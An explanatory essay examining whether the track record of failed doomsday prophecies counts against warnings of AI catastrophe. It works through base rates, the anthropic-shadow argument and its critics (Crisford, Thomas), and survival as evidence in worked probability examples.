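# "Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses": do failed doom predictions count against AI risk?

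## The argument that AI doom will fail like every earlier prophecy

Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humanity. A common reply, the track-record argument, is that people have predicted the end of the world for about two thousand years and have always been wrong, so the prediction about AI will probably be wrong too.

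One small exchange about this argument took place in May 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. On 5 May, Ryan Briggs (2022) compared warnings about AI with religious prophecy in *The AI messiah* and observed that such prophecies had all been wrong. On 17 May, the blogger Cold Button Issues replied in "Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses" that the count of failed prophecies is poor evidence about the danger, because only people whose world survived can look back and count them. Briggs's post drew 44 comments. The EA Forum's *Anthropics* page, an index of posts on how an observer's own existence bears on the evidence, lists the reply with 20 points and 13 comments. Most of those comments are an argument between the blogger and one reader over whether the reply misuses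 probability.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose an office fire alarm has rung 100 times, 5 times for a real fire and 95 times for burnt toast or a faulty sensor. When it rings again, a sensible first estimate of the chance of fire, before anyone checks for smoke, is 5%. This is the base rate, the share of past cases of a given kind that turned out a certain way, which serves as a starting estimate for a new case.

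The base rate depends on which past cases count as "of a given kind". Suppose 10 of the 100 alarms rang at night, when the kitchen was empty, and 4 of those 10 were fires. If an alarm rings at midnight, the base rate is 5% using all past alarms and 40% using only the night ones. The group used is called the reference class, and the logbook doesn't show which one to choose. The night alarms are more like the new case, but there are only 10 of them, so the rate they give is less reliable.

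Evidence about this particular alarm then changes the estimate. Suppose smoke reaches the stairs in 80% of fires and 4% of false alarms, and somebody smells it there. The smell is 20 times as likely if there is a fire as if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of fire by this ratio. With all past alarms as the reference class, the odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and rise to 20 to 19, slightly better than even. Evidence that is equally likely either way, such as the loudness of a bell that rings as loudly for burnt toast as for a fire, has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

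### The man who says God is coming

Briggs begins with a stranger who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years, or perhaps in 20. If people have prepared, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Otherwise, everyone will die or there will be hell on earth. Briggs then claims that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have the same form. The comparison does fit if a superintelligent machine takes God's place, since both stories have a being far above us, an unknown arrival date that might be near, a task to finish first, and an outcome that is either very good or very bad.

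Briggs gives claims of this form "very close to zero weight" because of their base rate. Humanity has heard many of them, and every one so far has been wrong.

One objection is that serious, well-informed people find the AI arguments convincing. This would not sway Briggs much. Surveys of experts or leading figures in the community making the claim, or in neighbouring ones, seem circular to Briggs, and anyone who deferred to such figures about earlier prophecies would have been wrong. A sect's elders are confident whether or not anything is coming, just as a fire alarm is equally loud whether or not there is a fire. Their confidence therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, and the estimate stays close to the base rate.

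I find no better support for this step than a comment from someone who rejected its conclusion.

The commenter, who was making a career in AI safety, described how most people respond to a long, clever argument for a strange conclusion. They have heard similar arguments, many of which turned out wrong, and have learned that sounding right is weak evidence of being right. The commenter called this state "epistemic learned helplessness", and Briggs agreed that the point was basically correct. Such experience gives people a respectable reason to remain unconvinced by an argument even when they can't find the flaw in it. The commenter still believed in AI risk because, in the commenter's view, people who work on it reason more carefully than most millenarians (believers in a coming total transformation of the world). Briggs attributed a very large share of the disagreement to how much each of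 them trusted the "inside view" (the details of the case at hand) over the "outside view" (the record of similar cases).

The point about surveys applies only to people who belong to a community because they believe in the danger. A chip designer who had no stake in the idea, looked into it and became convinced would be better evidence, because fewer such people would be convinced if the danger were imaginary. Briggs extends the suspicion to "adjacent communities" without saying who belongs to them. If the term is read broadly enough, no expert's opinion could ever count as evidence.

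### Which claims belong in the class

A commenter asked Briggs whether the reference class included only religious claims or any claim of sweeping change in the near future. Briggs defined it as all claims that a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon, and that people will enjoy heaven on earth if they do the right things before it arrives and perish if they do not. Briggs described this class as narrower than all transformative change but broader than any class that names a particular technology, and called it the natural starting point for thinking about AI.

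Warnings of nuclear war or plague fall outside that definition, since no being arrives and nobody expects paradise as a reward for preparing well. Apart from AI, the predictions that remain are almost all religious, so the near-zero base rate is in effect the success rate of religious prophecy. Commenters quickly objected to the grouping. Briggs also never counts the members of the class, saying only that there are "many".

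The post makes two independent claims, that predictions of this form fail and that warnings about AI resemble them. Briggs cares more about the resemblance than the talk of base rates suggests. The post lists habits that effective altruists share with congregations: they make pledges, tithe, hold mass gatherings, and study the texts of a recognised elite in small groups, and many keep special diets. Briggs writes that religious communities fairly often produce the idea of a messiah, so perhaps it is no surprise that part of this community wants to prepare for one. In the comments, Briggs said the main goal was to point out how messianic the claims are, which Briggs finds interesting as sociology, and not to talk people out of working on AI risk. Under the reply by Cold Button Issues, Briggs again defended the resemblance, calling it "at minimum an exceptional coincidence".

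A warning's resemblance to Christian prophecy is strong evidence against it only if warnings take that form much more often when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. If people who grew up among Christian stories describe every large and strange event as a coming and a judgement, real and imaginary dangers will both produce such warnings, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. Briggs took that possibility seriously, and in the same comment passed on another reader's suggestion that AI risk may be real but so unfamiliar that people fall back on a Christian-style story to describe it. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* similarly finds "striking resonances" between talk of human-level AI and old Christian debates, but holds that the risks are "very real".

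Another EA Forum post, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same resemblance. Its author considers climate scientists' warnings more credible than those of AI researchers because only the latter parallel Christian prophecy, and would therefore rank climate change above AI alignment. The author still accepts that AI is a risk and that alignment may deserve priority.

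In a later comment under the original post, Briggs said they would try harder to keep the two ideas apart in a rewrite. Briggs remained "as convinced as ever" that claims about a messianic AI are very likely wrong. But their popularity may show only that the people making them come from cultures under strong Abrahamic influence, and Briggs warned against becoming complacent about AI on that basis. The base rate therefore counts against the prediction that a god-like machine will bring either heaven or extinction, but not against the prediction that AI systems will do terrible damage, with no paradise as the alternative. Anyone who cites the post as a reason to ignore AI is going further than Briggs did.

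### The argument in 2026

Writers still make this argument, and some go further. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) starts from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates when someone expected the world to end, most of them from Jewish, Christian or Muslim tradition. Thelot then describes a plot that such stories share with the AI version. The world is in a bad state (imperfect human bodies), a prophet gives warning (the promise of superintelligence), a time of trials follows (mass job losses), humanity's survival comes into question (a machine that does not share human values), a higher power steps in (a researcher who solves alignment in time), and utopia begins (an age of abundance). Thelot concludes from this match that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

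The plot is too broad to support the claim that predictions of AI doom will fail like earlier prophecies. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids are real, and a true warning about one would fit the plot as well as a false one.

The list of 200 is more useful because it allows a rough calculation. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record, so no hits in 200 tries gives a probability of 1 in 202, or about half a percent. The rule assumes that the predictions are independent trials with the same chance of success, which they plainly are not. If no god is going to end the world, most of the 200 failed for that one reason. Still, the figure shows that a base rate "close to zero" can be half a percent, which is high for human extinction. A commenter on Briggs's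 post remarked that one could give the sceptical view significant credence and still think work on AI risk very good in expectation, given how bad a takeover would be and how few people work on the problem.

In April 2026 Palladium published Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a version of the argument that has almost no religion in it and lists technological failures instead. After the First World War, politicians and pundits expected new weapons to finish civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. After 1945 people feared nuclear blast, then worldwide fallout, then in the 1980s nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation within the 1970s, and *The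 Limits to Growth* (1972) added exhausted resources and runaway pollution. The most recent fears on the list are global warming and now AI.

Landau-Taylor says that religious millenarianism resembles these fears only "a little bit", because millenarians expect Christ, not technology, to bring a permanent utopia. So Palladium and Briggs reach the same conclusion about AI, though their reference classes share almost no members besides AI.

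Landau-Taylor attributes these recurring fears to the shock that the world wars gave to people who had believed in steady moral progress. On this account, the Industrial Revolution of the 1770s produced no popular fear of a technological apocalypse, and neither did the age of trains and electric light a century later, though some intellectuals worried that the coal would run out. The fear became general only after 1918. Since then, Landau-Taylor argues, the mainstream view has been that it is man's nature to destroy himself with technology, and the public has wanted stories that fill in the details.

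Doom predictions follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound as far as it goes. Some of them then make looser assumptions and describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread this scenario without the caveats. The public expects the apocalypse for 20 or 30 years and then loses interest, mostly without anyone having refuted the original case. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is always the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". He thinks forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive make this leap, and he dismisses surveys of researchers as uninformative, much as Briggs did.

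This is plausible as history of ideas, but demand for doom stories explains why people believe them, not whether a given one is true. The list of failures also needs sorting before it can be used to estimate a base rate. Ehrlich gave a date for his famines, and it passed without them. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, which has not happened. Landau-Taylor argues that smoke from oil fires in 1991 and wildfires in 2017 did not behave as the models required, which is a better objection than the passage of time. On pollution, Palladium reports that wealthy countries mandated filters, treatment plants and cleaner processes throughout the 1970s and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People removed these dangers, so they are poor examples of false alarms. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right that bombers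 would burn cities, in a war that by Landau-Taylor's figures killed about seven percent of Europe's population.

Landau-Taylor's case does not rest on counting failed predictions. Landau-Taylor grants that technology's power to destroy grows over time, that we are surely closer to a catastrophe than in 1918, and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, but asks for a complete argument, with no step accepted because of graphs or famous names. Landau-Taylor then concludes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation, without examining what current AI systems can do. The essay criticises the forecasters of doom because they "just kind of feel a vibe", but it offers little more than that to support its own conclusion.

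## The reply that only survivors can count the failures

Cold Button Issues answered Briggs without defending any forecast about AI. The post opens with replies that other people might give. Some might say that modern arguments for catastrophe are more sophisticated than the old ones, or that philosophers and scientists predict the end of the world better than pastors and theologians do. The blogger responds only "Maybe." Others might say that there are specific reasons to fear AI regardless of how earlier prophecies turned out, or that the record of religious forecasts is irrelevant to secular ones.

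Anyone who gives these replies has to argue about the merits of the AI case or about reference classes. Briggs had already said that persuasive arguments from confident people would count for little, and the dispute over reference classes had no obvious end. The blogger preferred a reply that avoided both subjects.

The blogger argues that we must be living in a world that didn't end, because otherwise we wouldn't be around to observe it. Suppose a preacher in each of 1,000 worlds announces that everyone will die on Tuesday, and 900 of them are right. On Wednesday, people are alive only in the 100 worlds where the preacher was wrong. They would have seen the same thing if all 1,000 preachers had been wrong. So survivors seem to learn nothing from a failed prophecy about how good preachers are, and the blogger writes that, for all we know, they "may be great at their job".

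This reply works only for prophecies that would leave no witnesses if they came true. Billions of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have confirmed them, and people would have noticed a messiah who brought heaven on earth.

### The model behind the reply

The blogger took the reasoning from *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis* by Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and Sandberg and Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford. *Anthropic Shadow* argued that scientists underestimate the risk of rare natural catastrophes when they judge it by how often such events happened in the past. The cause is an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. "Anthropic" means relating to the existence of observers, and the "shadow" is the set of disasters that no observer could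 find in their own past.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the idea but attributes its appeal to a comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch of large fish is little or no evidence about how many small ones are in the pond. Similarly, nobody could look into Earth's past and find a disaster that had permanently ended life here.

The simplest version of the model has one period of time and one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. P is the chance that the catastrophe happens in that period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. Observers can exist at the end of the period because nothing happened, which has a chance of 1 − P, or because the catastrophe happened and people came through it, which has a chance of P times Q. Of all the histories that end with observers, the share that contain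 a catastrophe is therefore:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues consider an eruption that has an even chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5) and that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving (Q = 0.1). Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption gives 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

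If the same odds apply in every period, survivors who look back over a long history will find an eruption in about one period out of eleven. A naive estimate that sets P equal to this observed frequency would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

The gap depends heavily on how deadly the catastrophe is. If people survived nine eruptions out of ten, the factor would be only 1.06 for the same P. The gap also grows as the catastrophe becomes rarer. With Q back at 0.1 and P at 1 in 100, the factor is 9.9, close to its ceiling of 10.

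Ćirković and colleagues conclude from their example that the real probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas finds it hard to tell what they are claiming. Their calculation starts from a known P and works out F, what survivors should expect to find, but a geologist knows F and wants P. Multiplying F by 5.5 to get P requires a further argument, and critics reply that survival is itself evidence of a low P.

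### Disasters that nobody survives

The blog post depends most on the case where Q is 0, because a preacher who says everyone will die is predicting an event with no survivors. The formula then gives 0 for any P below 1. Every surviving planet has no such catastrophe in its record, whether the catastrophe strikes one planet in a million or all but one. Ćirković and colleagues therefore put "no confidence" in estimates drawn from the historical record when the event is sure to wipe out humanity.

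Their main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would destroy everything it reached. Some physicists had wondered whether a particle collider could set it off. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than any collider could reach in the near future, and both were still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this "should provide us no comfort", because if cosmic rays had triggered a collapse, no one would have been left to notice. They find the same mistake in a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

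Bostrom had made a similar case five years earlier with the physicist Max Tegmark, in a short article in *Nature* that Thomas quotes at length. They denied that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years shows that natural disasters capable of ending it are extremely rare. If observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise, they argued, Earth's survival for that long does not by itself let us reject with 99% confidence the hypothesis that something sterilises a typical region of space every 1,000 years.

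At that rate, a given planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is about 1 in a number written as 1 followed by two million zeros. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that these odds don't matter to anyone able to ask about them, because observers exist only in places that were lucky. The argument requires that somebody survives somewhere, which at such odds would take an unimaginably large number of planets.

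Tegmark and Bostrom could still set an upper limit on the danger, using the date Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because a planet that forms late needs its region of space to stay intact for longer. Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that vacuum decay starts somewhere in the volume of our galaxy less than once in a billion years. Ćirković and colleagues cite this result as proof that accounting for the shadow can improve an estimate. The limit does not cover dangers that appear only when somebody builds the technology for them, such as engineered microorganisms.

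### From craters to prophecies

Cold Button Issues writes that we are "doomed to under-estimate the risk of the world ending". The 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that the shadow lowers estimates for a hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that is still quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists know mainly from records on Earth. Of the blogger's examples, which are asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts (brief, extremely powerful cosmic explosions), supervolcanoes fit this description best. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly and now rely on such searches more than on old craters. They can also count gamma-ray bursts in distant galaxies, whose history did not need to produce human beings.

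Ćirković and colleagues see a possible trace of the shadow in the list of known impact craters, which includes no very large recent ones. If an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit Earth in the last million years, we would not be here. They add that life can take tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, so an earlier strike could also have prevented humans from evolving. But rarity alone would leave much the same gap. If asteroids of a certain size hit once in 100 million years, the chance of a hit in the last million is only about 1%, even on a planet where a hit would not affect whether anyone exists to record it.

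AI hardly fits the model. Ćirković and colleagues list it among the dangers that people create, but they deal mainly with natural ones and say that deep history generally reveals little about the human-made kind. Geologists have no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate a frequency, so there is no such estimate for the anthropic shadow to distort. Briggs's base rate is a count of predictions, and the blogger applies the paper's reasoning about hazards to the people who predict them, which Ćirković and colleagues never do.

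The post's practical advice is not specific to AI either. The blogger suggests more research into how much danger the world faces from various threats, and perhaps measures that would let humanity survive several kinds of disaster, such as settling other planets. In the model, settlement raises Q. A colony on Mars could survive an asteroid that hit Earth, but not vacuum decay, which would spread to Mars too.

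The post then raises the "less optimistic" possibility that the far future may be much emptier than we think, so maybe we should enjoy ourselves or, more altruistically, help people alive today. If humanity faces a steady one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, it can expect to last about a million years, and preventing a single 1% risk of extinction saves 10,000 years on average. If the steady chance is really 1 in 1,000, preventing that 1% risk saves only 10 years. A hidden danger from supervolcanoes would therefore make work on AI risk less valuable for the far future, unless somebody could reduce the volcanic danger too. The post's argument could thus weaken one of the main reasons for working on AI risk, even though it was meant to stop readers taking comfort from failed prophecies.

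### Near-misses

One commenter, who had not read the papers, thought the shadow was a weak argument for asteroids, supervolcanoes and arguably nuclear weapons, because scientists know of few, if any, events that nearly caused total extinction. This is a good objection, because survivors can still find evidence of disasters that almost killed everybody. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, survivors looking back over 100 million years should find about nine eruptions, each of which had a 90% chance of killing everybody. If they found none, they would have good reason to doubt those figures.

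Ćirković and colleagues also extend their model to a series of possible disasters. Survivors who find no disasters in their past learn nothing about how deadly one would be. If they start with no opinion about Q, the chance of surviving a disaster, and then find two disasters in their past, their average estimate of Q rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The paper's best candidate for a near-miss is the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

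The commenter then tried to rescue the argument by imagining observers who seem very similar to us but face a much higher risk of asteroids or supervolcanoes. The commenter suggested that their observations would be similar to those of our own ancestors. If so, past false alarms are not strong evidence about a new kind of apocalypse, because everyone able to review them belongs to a population in which no apocalypse happened. On rereading this, the commenter worried that it was "too clever".

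The worry is justified, because the repair conflicts with the earlier objection. People who lived among many more large asteroids would probably also live among more medium-sized ones, and would find their craters. Ćirković and colleagues say that scientists could in principle reduce the bias by extrapolating from smaller impacts, but that it is unclear where the extrapolation should start. The repaired argument is more convincing for all-or-nothing dangers such as vacuum decay, where a higher risk would leave no lesser damage to find.

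### What Briggs and the blogger conceded

Briggs commented under the post too, and agreed with Cold Button Issues about anthropic reasoning, but found its "fundamentally unscientific nature" unsettling. This was a large concession, because if nobody could have recorded a successful prophecy of extinction, the lack of successes can't by itself support a base rate close to zero. But Briggs still held that claims about AI resemble messianic prophecy. The point about survivors doesn't affect that comparison, because it doesn't depend on how many prophecies failed.

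The blogger replied that the two did seem similar and that they liked this part of Briggs's post. The blogger also restated the main claim more mildly than in the line about preachers, saying that failed predictions "don't give that much evidence" for dismissing future ones. The blogger was somewhat uneasy even about this, mostly trusting anthropic reasoning but hearing "a voice in my head telling me I'm crazy" when applying it.

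In the same reply, the blogger wrote that religious prophecies may be "a little different", because most people who predict that God will end the world probably mean that every possible world ends. Our survival past the predicted date refutes such a prophecy, whereas a forecaster who said only that a disaster was likely could reply that we may be the lucky survivors. Briggs's reference class consists almost entirely of religious prophecies, so if the blogger is right about what the prophets meant, most of the failures Briggs had in mind are real failures.

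## Whether survival is evidence that the danger was small

Toby Crisford, the reader who argued with the blogger under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, accepted the arithmetic of the 2010 model but denied that it shows any bias in estimates of P. P can affect our existence only by making catastrophes more or less common. So once we know how many happened, Crisford argued, our existence is no further evidence about P, and the naive estimate needs no correction.

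Crisford gave an example without deaths, in which someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times beside a blue tile. After each head, they paint the tile red with probability 1 − Q, and it stays red. People who finish with a blue tile have, on average, thrown fewer heads than the coin's bias would predict, just as survivors have fewer catastrophes behind them. But someone who has counted the heads should not adjust the count because the tile is blue. If Q is 0.1 and there was one head, the tile had a 10% chance of staying blue however biased the coin was, so the colour has a likelihood ratio of 1.

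The blogger replied that people with tiles of both colours are right on average, whereas after an apocalypse only the lucky are left to make estimates. If an assassin announced a plan to kill everyone about to throw more heads than average, anyone who survived would know that their count was too low. Crisford asked why finding out that you are alive should differ from finding out that your tile is blue. The blogger answered that people can see a red tile but cannot observe being dead. Crisford saw the difference but not why it should change the answer, since the same reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion about the tile.

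The blogger is right about the assassin, but the example differs from volcanoes because the assassin must know the coin's bias, P. The assassin kills people who throw more heads than P predicts, so survivors can infer that P is at least as high as the frequency of heads they observed. An eruption is equally deadly whether eruptions are common or rare, so P affects who survives only by changing how often eruptions happen.

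### Two effects that cancel

Later in 2022 Crisford set out the argument at length in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Crisford imagined a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. If the sky is still blue, the planet has probably had fewer catastrophes than average. Inhabitants correcting for this must also consider that the sky is more likely to have stayed blue if catastrophes are rare. Crisford showed that the two effects cancel exactly.

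Suppose each catastrophe has a 90% chance of turning the sky green. The sky is still blue, and the record shows one catastrophe in 11 periods. The inhabitants want to know whether P, the chance of a catastrophe in each period, is 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is still blue | 0.14% | 39% | P = 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
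| One catastrophe in 11 periods, given a blue sky | 39% | 9.9% | P = 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | P = 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| One catastrophe in 11 periods, ignoring the sky | 0.54% | 39% | P = 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the bias behind the anthropic shadow. Among planets with blue skies, a record of one catastrophe in 11 periods is evidence for the higher risk. But the blue sky is much stronger evidence for the lower risk, and the combined odds are the same as if nobody had looked at the sky. Defenders of the anthropic shadow must explain why the first row no longer counts when a catastrophe kills people instead of changing the sky.

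### Two guns

They could say that existence is never surprising, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Crisford tested this idea with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is never evidence, the player should still think both guns equally likely.

Crisford thought this absurd and added that it would undermine a common argument in cosmology. Several constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow ranges that permit life, and some people take this as evidence that many universes exist with different constants. That argument fails if our existence is never surprising.

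A commenter, Jonas Moss, initially defended the idea by distinguishing a bird's-eye view, which includes every world, from the worm's-eye view of a creature that can live only under a blue sky. Suppose someone outside the universe draws worlds at random, throws away any with a green sky, and gives the first blue one to a recipient. The recipient was certain to get a blue sky, so should use only the second row of the table. Moss thought survivors were in much the same position. Moss also found it obvious that a player who survived the guns had learned nothing, and distrusted intuition in such puzzles anyway.

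Crisford then asked what the player should do in a second round. A player who learned nothing from surviving the first has no reason to prefer either gun and might as well switch. But anyone who switches must fire the dangerous gun once, so their chance of surviving both rounds is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.1%. Someone who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about 50% of the time, because they have a 50% chance of having picked the safer gun. An onlooker would therefore bet on the player who treats survival as evidence and keeps the same gun. Crisford applied the same reasoning to two planets, one of which is known to suffer far more catastrophes, and concluded that people who evolved on one of them would do better to stay there.

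This persuaded Moss. A player who takes the worm's-eye view treats survival as certain when learning from the first shot, but as uncertain when deciding about the second. Moss wrote that "we can't condition and uncondition on an event willy-nilly" and withdrew the original comment, but remained uneasy about "pretending we could have observed non-existence". The betting argument shows that people who ignore the evidence from their survival will make bad decisions about the risks they still face, though it doesn't prove that survival changes probabilities in some deeper sense.

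### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas's paper uses an example about diet to show what is wrong with Moss's picture of discarded worlds. David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he chose people who had already lived that long. If he had instead picked the same ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence that the diet was healthy.

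Thomas tests whether human survivors are more like the first group or the second by starting with a simple coin case and changing one thing at a time. In Ordinary Coin, Jacob tosses a coin many times and becomes confident that P, the chance of heads, is close to F, the observed frequency of heads. In Barking Dog, his dog has a known chance of barking each time the coin lands heads but happens to stay quiet. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

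In The Martians, an eruption on Earth replaces the head and extinction replaces the bark. Jill, who is safe on Mars, studies Earth's geological record and finds no fatal eruption. In Supervolcano, Jack studies the same record from Earth. Only Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption, so any anthropic shadow should make their estimates differ.

Thomas argues that survival isn't evidence that the danger was small. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about eruptions, and can even agree that Jack is the Earthling and Jill the Martian. Jack then knows only one thing that Jill doesn't, which is "I am Jack". Given what they share, each of them could only be Jack or Jill, and the two possibilities are equally likely whatever P is. So learning which one he is gives Jack no reason to revise his estimate of P.

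The earlier step from the dog to the Martians is weaker, because an extinction, unlike a bark, changes how many people will ever live. Suppose Jacob forgot who he was and knew only that he was somebody. Learning "I am Jacob" would then favour a world of 10 people over one of 100 by a factor of 10, because he had a better chance of being Jacob in the smaller world. He therefore can't always match his beliefs to the known chances both before and after he learns who he is. Thomas matches them after, because he thinks ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on how a toss affects the future population. Thomas expects this to be controversial, but everybody already reasons about coins this way.

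Thomas sums up the result in three claims. Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Given that life survived, the frequency of such events in the record is evidence that the true rate is higher. These two effects cancel, so the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

The factor of 5.5 from the 2010 model comes from looking only at (B). It describes what survivors will find if P is known. A geologist who wants to estimate P and has found eruptions in one period out of 11 should put it at about 1 in 11, if the record is long enough. Thomas calls looking only at (B) a form of base-rate neglect. A negative test may be very unlikely in a sick patient, but if the patient was almost certainly sick to begin with, one negative result may not be enough to convince a doctor that the patient is well.

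Thomas trusts the record even when Q is 0, the case in which Ćirković and colleagues trust it least. He thinks Jack should then be confident that P is close to 0, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should be confident that it rarely lands heads.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated humanity's natural extinction risk from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. They worried that their estimate might be misleading if a species needs a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. If that took the full 200,000 years, survival would give no evidence about the risk under their adjusted method. Thomas replies that surviving those years is itself evidence of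 low risk, and that including it restores the original ratio of a million to one.

Tegmark and Bostrom designed their method to avoid the anthropic shadow. For vacuum decay, it gives a typical wait of at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Thomas simply counts our survival since the Big Bang as evidence and gets 4.5 billion years.

One reader of the paper objected to Thomas's reasoning with a game, then simulated the game and found that the reasoning gave the best strategy. A player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if a red one comes up. After many draws, the survivors may either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk of death. They have seen no red balls, so by Thomas's reasoning they should all draw again, even those whose jars are 20% red. This is still the best strategy overall because most players with such jars die before they get to choose. After 20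 draws, about 12 in 1,000 players remain if a fifth of the balls are red, compared with 818 in 1,000 if only 1% are.

The same reader had pointed out that few people would stake their lives on an ordinary-looking coin landing heads again just because it had done so 30 times. Prior knowledge can outweigh a run of luck. But 30 heads favour a coin that lands heads 99% of the time over a fair one by about 800 million to 1, so the prior belief that the coin is fair would have to be extremely strong to outweigh them.

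### One world and the Cold War

Thomas's choice about when to match beliefs to chances is part of a wider dispute over how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if a world were picked according to its prior probability and you were then picked at random from its observers. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Suppose humanity will number either a billion people in total or a trillion, with equal probability, and you know that you are a particular one of the first billion. Under SSA, this favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which is the doomsday argument. Under SIA, the larger total starts out favoured by 1,000 to 1, which cancels that shift and leaves the odds even.

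The two rules give the same answer about the anthropic shadow if there is only one inhabited world. In a simple example from the debate, based on the Cold War, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Imagine 1,000 possible histories under each hypothesis, with only one of the 2,000 being real. People live after the war in 10 of the dangerous histories and 900 of the safer ones. Anyone who finds themselves living after the war should therefore lower their probability for the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 10 in 910, or 1.1%.

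SSA gives this answer because half the people in every surviving history live after the war, whichever hypothesis is true. SIA gives it because every surviving history has the same total population. SIA starts with a lower probability of high danger, about 35%, because dangerous histories contain fewer people on average, but it also ends at 1.1%.

If the anthropic shadow were total, the probability would stay at 50%. This would require a rule that first picks a date and then picks a world where somebody is alive at that date, without making the dangerous worlds any less likely. One reader who defended Thomas's paper described such a rule but doubted that anyone endorses it.

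### Many inhabited worlds

The shadow is easier to defend if there are many inhabited worlds. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the EA Forum, starts from the argument that a universe so well suited to life must have had a designer. A standard objection is that if enough universes exist, some will suit life by chance. The essay argues that, if this objection works, the existence of many worlds also undermines treating the absence of a global nuclear catastrophe as evidence that the past risk was low, because with enough worlds, some will survive a long series of close calls.

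Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets exist, each goes through a cold war, and all face the same risk of extinction, either 99% or 10%. About 10 planets would survive if the risk is 99%, and about 900 if it is 10%, so some people will almost certainly survive either way. Under SSA, what the survivors should conclude depends on their observer class, the set of observers from which they treat themselves as randomly drawn.

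If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, 1% of its members live after a cold war under the dangerous hypothesis and 47% under the safer one, so survivors should give the dangerous hypothesis a probability of about 2%. But if the class includes only people who live after a cold war, survivors learn nothing from being in that position, because every member is in it under either hypothesis. The probability then stays at 50%, and the anthropic shadow again applies in full. SIA gives 1.1% with either class.

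Crisford found the same pattern for catastrophes in general. If there are many inhabited planets, the anthropic shadow appears when the observer class contains only people at the same point in their planet's history. With a broader class, the shadow disappears, leaving the naive estimate adjusted by the doomsday argument. That adjustment accounts for the difference between 1.1% and 2% here.

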